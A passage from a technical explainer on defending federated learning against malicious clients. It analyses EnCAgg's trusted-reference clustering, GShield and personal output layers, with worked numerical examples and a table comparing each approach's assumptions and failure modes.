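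This step would lose honest clients whose updates are too scattered to join the cluster, so EnCAgg tries to recover them. The server sets aside the updates that DBSCAN labeled as noise and trains a small neural network to generate artificial points near the edge of the honest cluster. It then runs DBSCAN again on the real and artificial points together. If an artificial point lies between the cluster and a scattered honest update, DBSCAN can connect the two and include the update in the cluster. The server discards the artificial points before it averages the accepted updates.

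With 60% malicious clients, EnCAgg kept CIFAR-10 accuracy between 80.4% and 81.5% under three attacks, compared with 81.6% without an attack. Most competing defenses fell below 20%. In another test, the attacker knew the method and hid its changes outside the two directions that the server examines. EnCAgg still reached 94.7% accuracy with 60% malicious clients, while the other defenses reached 70% to 76%.

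The bridges contributed little in a news recommendation test with 10% malicious clients. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed the generator, performance fell by only about 0.1 percentage points, compared with about 0.7 points when they removed the reduction to two dimensions. The test may have included few scattered honest clients, or their data may have resembled the accepted clients' data. The paper doesn't state how skewed the image data were, so its image results can't show whether the method protects honest subgroups under strong skew.

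#### Does the reference cover every honest subgroup?

EnCAgg replaces the assumption of an honest majority, but it still accepts only one cluster. This can exclude an honest subgroup even if the server knows some of its members. Suppose the server knows four honest clients, two from each of two subgroups. Clients in the same subgroup are 1 apart, and clients in different subgroups are 10 apart. The six pairwise distances are 1, 1, 10, 10, 10 and 10.

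With the published setting, the server uses the second shortest distance, so the radius is 1 and both clients that set it come from the same subgroup. If the other subgroup has at least five members close together, it forms a separate cluster. The server then discards that cluster, including two clients it knows to be honest. It could avoid this by accepting every cluster that contains a known honest client, but attackers might then try to join any of those clusters.

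Even with that change, the server would need a trusted client in each subgroup. If it picks trusted clients at random from the honest ones and a subgroup makes up 10% of them, five trusted clients will miss that subgroup 59% of the time. The server needs 29 to have a 95% chance of including at least one member. A collaboration between a few hospitals would have to trust nearly all of them in advance.

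EnCAgg also shares FLAC's premise that malicious updates are more alike than honest ones. The reference makes it less dependent on this premise, because the server doesn't flag a cluster just because it is tight. But the generator relies on leftover honest updates being closer to the honest cluster than malicious ones are. If a stealthy attacker's update is closer to the cluster than an unusual honest client's, a bridge long enough to reach the honest update can admit the malicious one too.

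*GShield*, a defense from December 2025, models honest updates during an initial trusted phase and checks later updates against that reference, so it doesn't need a permanent list of honest clients. The reference could describe several honest subgroups if they all took part in that phase, but a hospital that joined later with a new scanner would still look like an outlier.

Honest updates also change during training, so a description of them from the early rounds may become wrong for every client. If the server keeps revising the description using accepted clients' updates, an attacker can try to shift it gradually. If it doesn't, false positives may increase.

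### Sharing only part of the model

The methods above try to filter updates even though honest ones differ. Giving each client its own output layer can remove some of these differences before the updates reach the server. The clients share the earlier layers, which turn inputs into features, but each client keeps its own output layer, which turns features into answers. The server combines only the updates to the shared layers, using a robust rule.

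Toso and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, this removes the lasting error from heterogeneity. A small linear model shows where that error comes from. The inputs have two independent coordinates with variance 1. The correct answer is the first coordinate for one honest client and minus the first coordinate for the other. If both must use the same weights *w*, their gradients are *w* − (1, 0) and *w* + (1, 0), which stay 2 apart throughout training.

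Now suppose the clients share a direction *b*, and each multiplies the resulting feature by its own number *h*. If the best weights for client *k* are $\theta_k$, its gradient for the shared part is

$$h_k\,(h_k b - \theta_k)$$

When *b* = (0.8, 0.6), the best personal multipliers are 0.8 for one client and −0.8 for the other, and both clients send the gradient (−0.288, 0.384). Only the personal layers now reflect the clients' disagreement about the answer, so it no longer helps a malicious client hide.

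This also makes some attacks harmless. If a malicious client reverses all its answers but otherwise trains as instructed, it looks just like the second client. Its update to the shared direction is as useful as an honest one, and the client damages only its own output layer. But an attacker can also send an arbitrary update for the shared layers, so the server still needs a robust rule.

#### When clients need different features

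The method works only if one set of features can serve all honest clients. Suppose a third honest client's correct answer is the second coordinate. Its best multiplier for *b* = (0.8, 0.6) is 0.6, and its gradient is (0.288, −0.384), the exact opposite of the other two clients' gradients. The model needs two shared directions to fit all three clients, so the designer has to make the shared part large enough without knowing in advance how the clients differ.

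Personal output layers are better suited to label skew, because it strongly affects the output layer. Feature skew can be harder to handle. If images from two scanners need different processing in the early layers, personal output layers don't remove that difference, and the honest clients may still form two clusters.

The clients also end up with different models. A hospital with few patients has little data for fitting its own output layer, and a new hospital has no output layer until it trains one. If a hospital has never seen a certain disease, its output layer has no examples to learn it from, even if the shared features represent the disease well. Personal models therefore can't simply replace the global one if each hospital must recognize diseases that occur only at other hospitals.

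Backdoors also remain possible. If attackers train the shared layers to give a stop sign with a sticker the same features as a speed limit sign, every honest client's output layer will misread it. Keeping output layers personal removes misleading differences between honest clients, but it also prevents the server from inspecting the layer where changed labels are often easiest to detect.

### What each approach needs

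| Approach | What the server needs to know | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering inside several clusters | Which clients have similar data | Attackers outnumber honest clients in a small cluster; BoBa's class estimates miss feature skew |
| Flagging the tighter group, as in FLAC | No individual honest clients, but attackers must be more alike than honest clients | Honest clients with very similar data form the tighter group |
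| Bucketing | An upper limit on the malicious share, to choose the bucket size | Malicious clients spoil too many buckets |
| Nearest-neighbor mixing | The number of malicious clients to prepare for | An honest subgroup is no larger than that number, or attackers stay close to the honest updates |
| Trusted reference | Some honest clients or an honest training phase, covering every subgroup | A subgroup is missing from the reference; EnCAgg accepts only one cluster even if the reference covers several |
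| Personal output layers | Which part of the model all honest clients can share | Clients need incompatible features, or a backdoor affects the shared layers |
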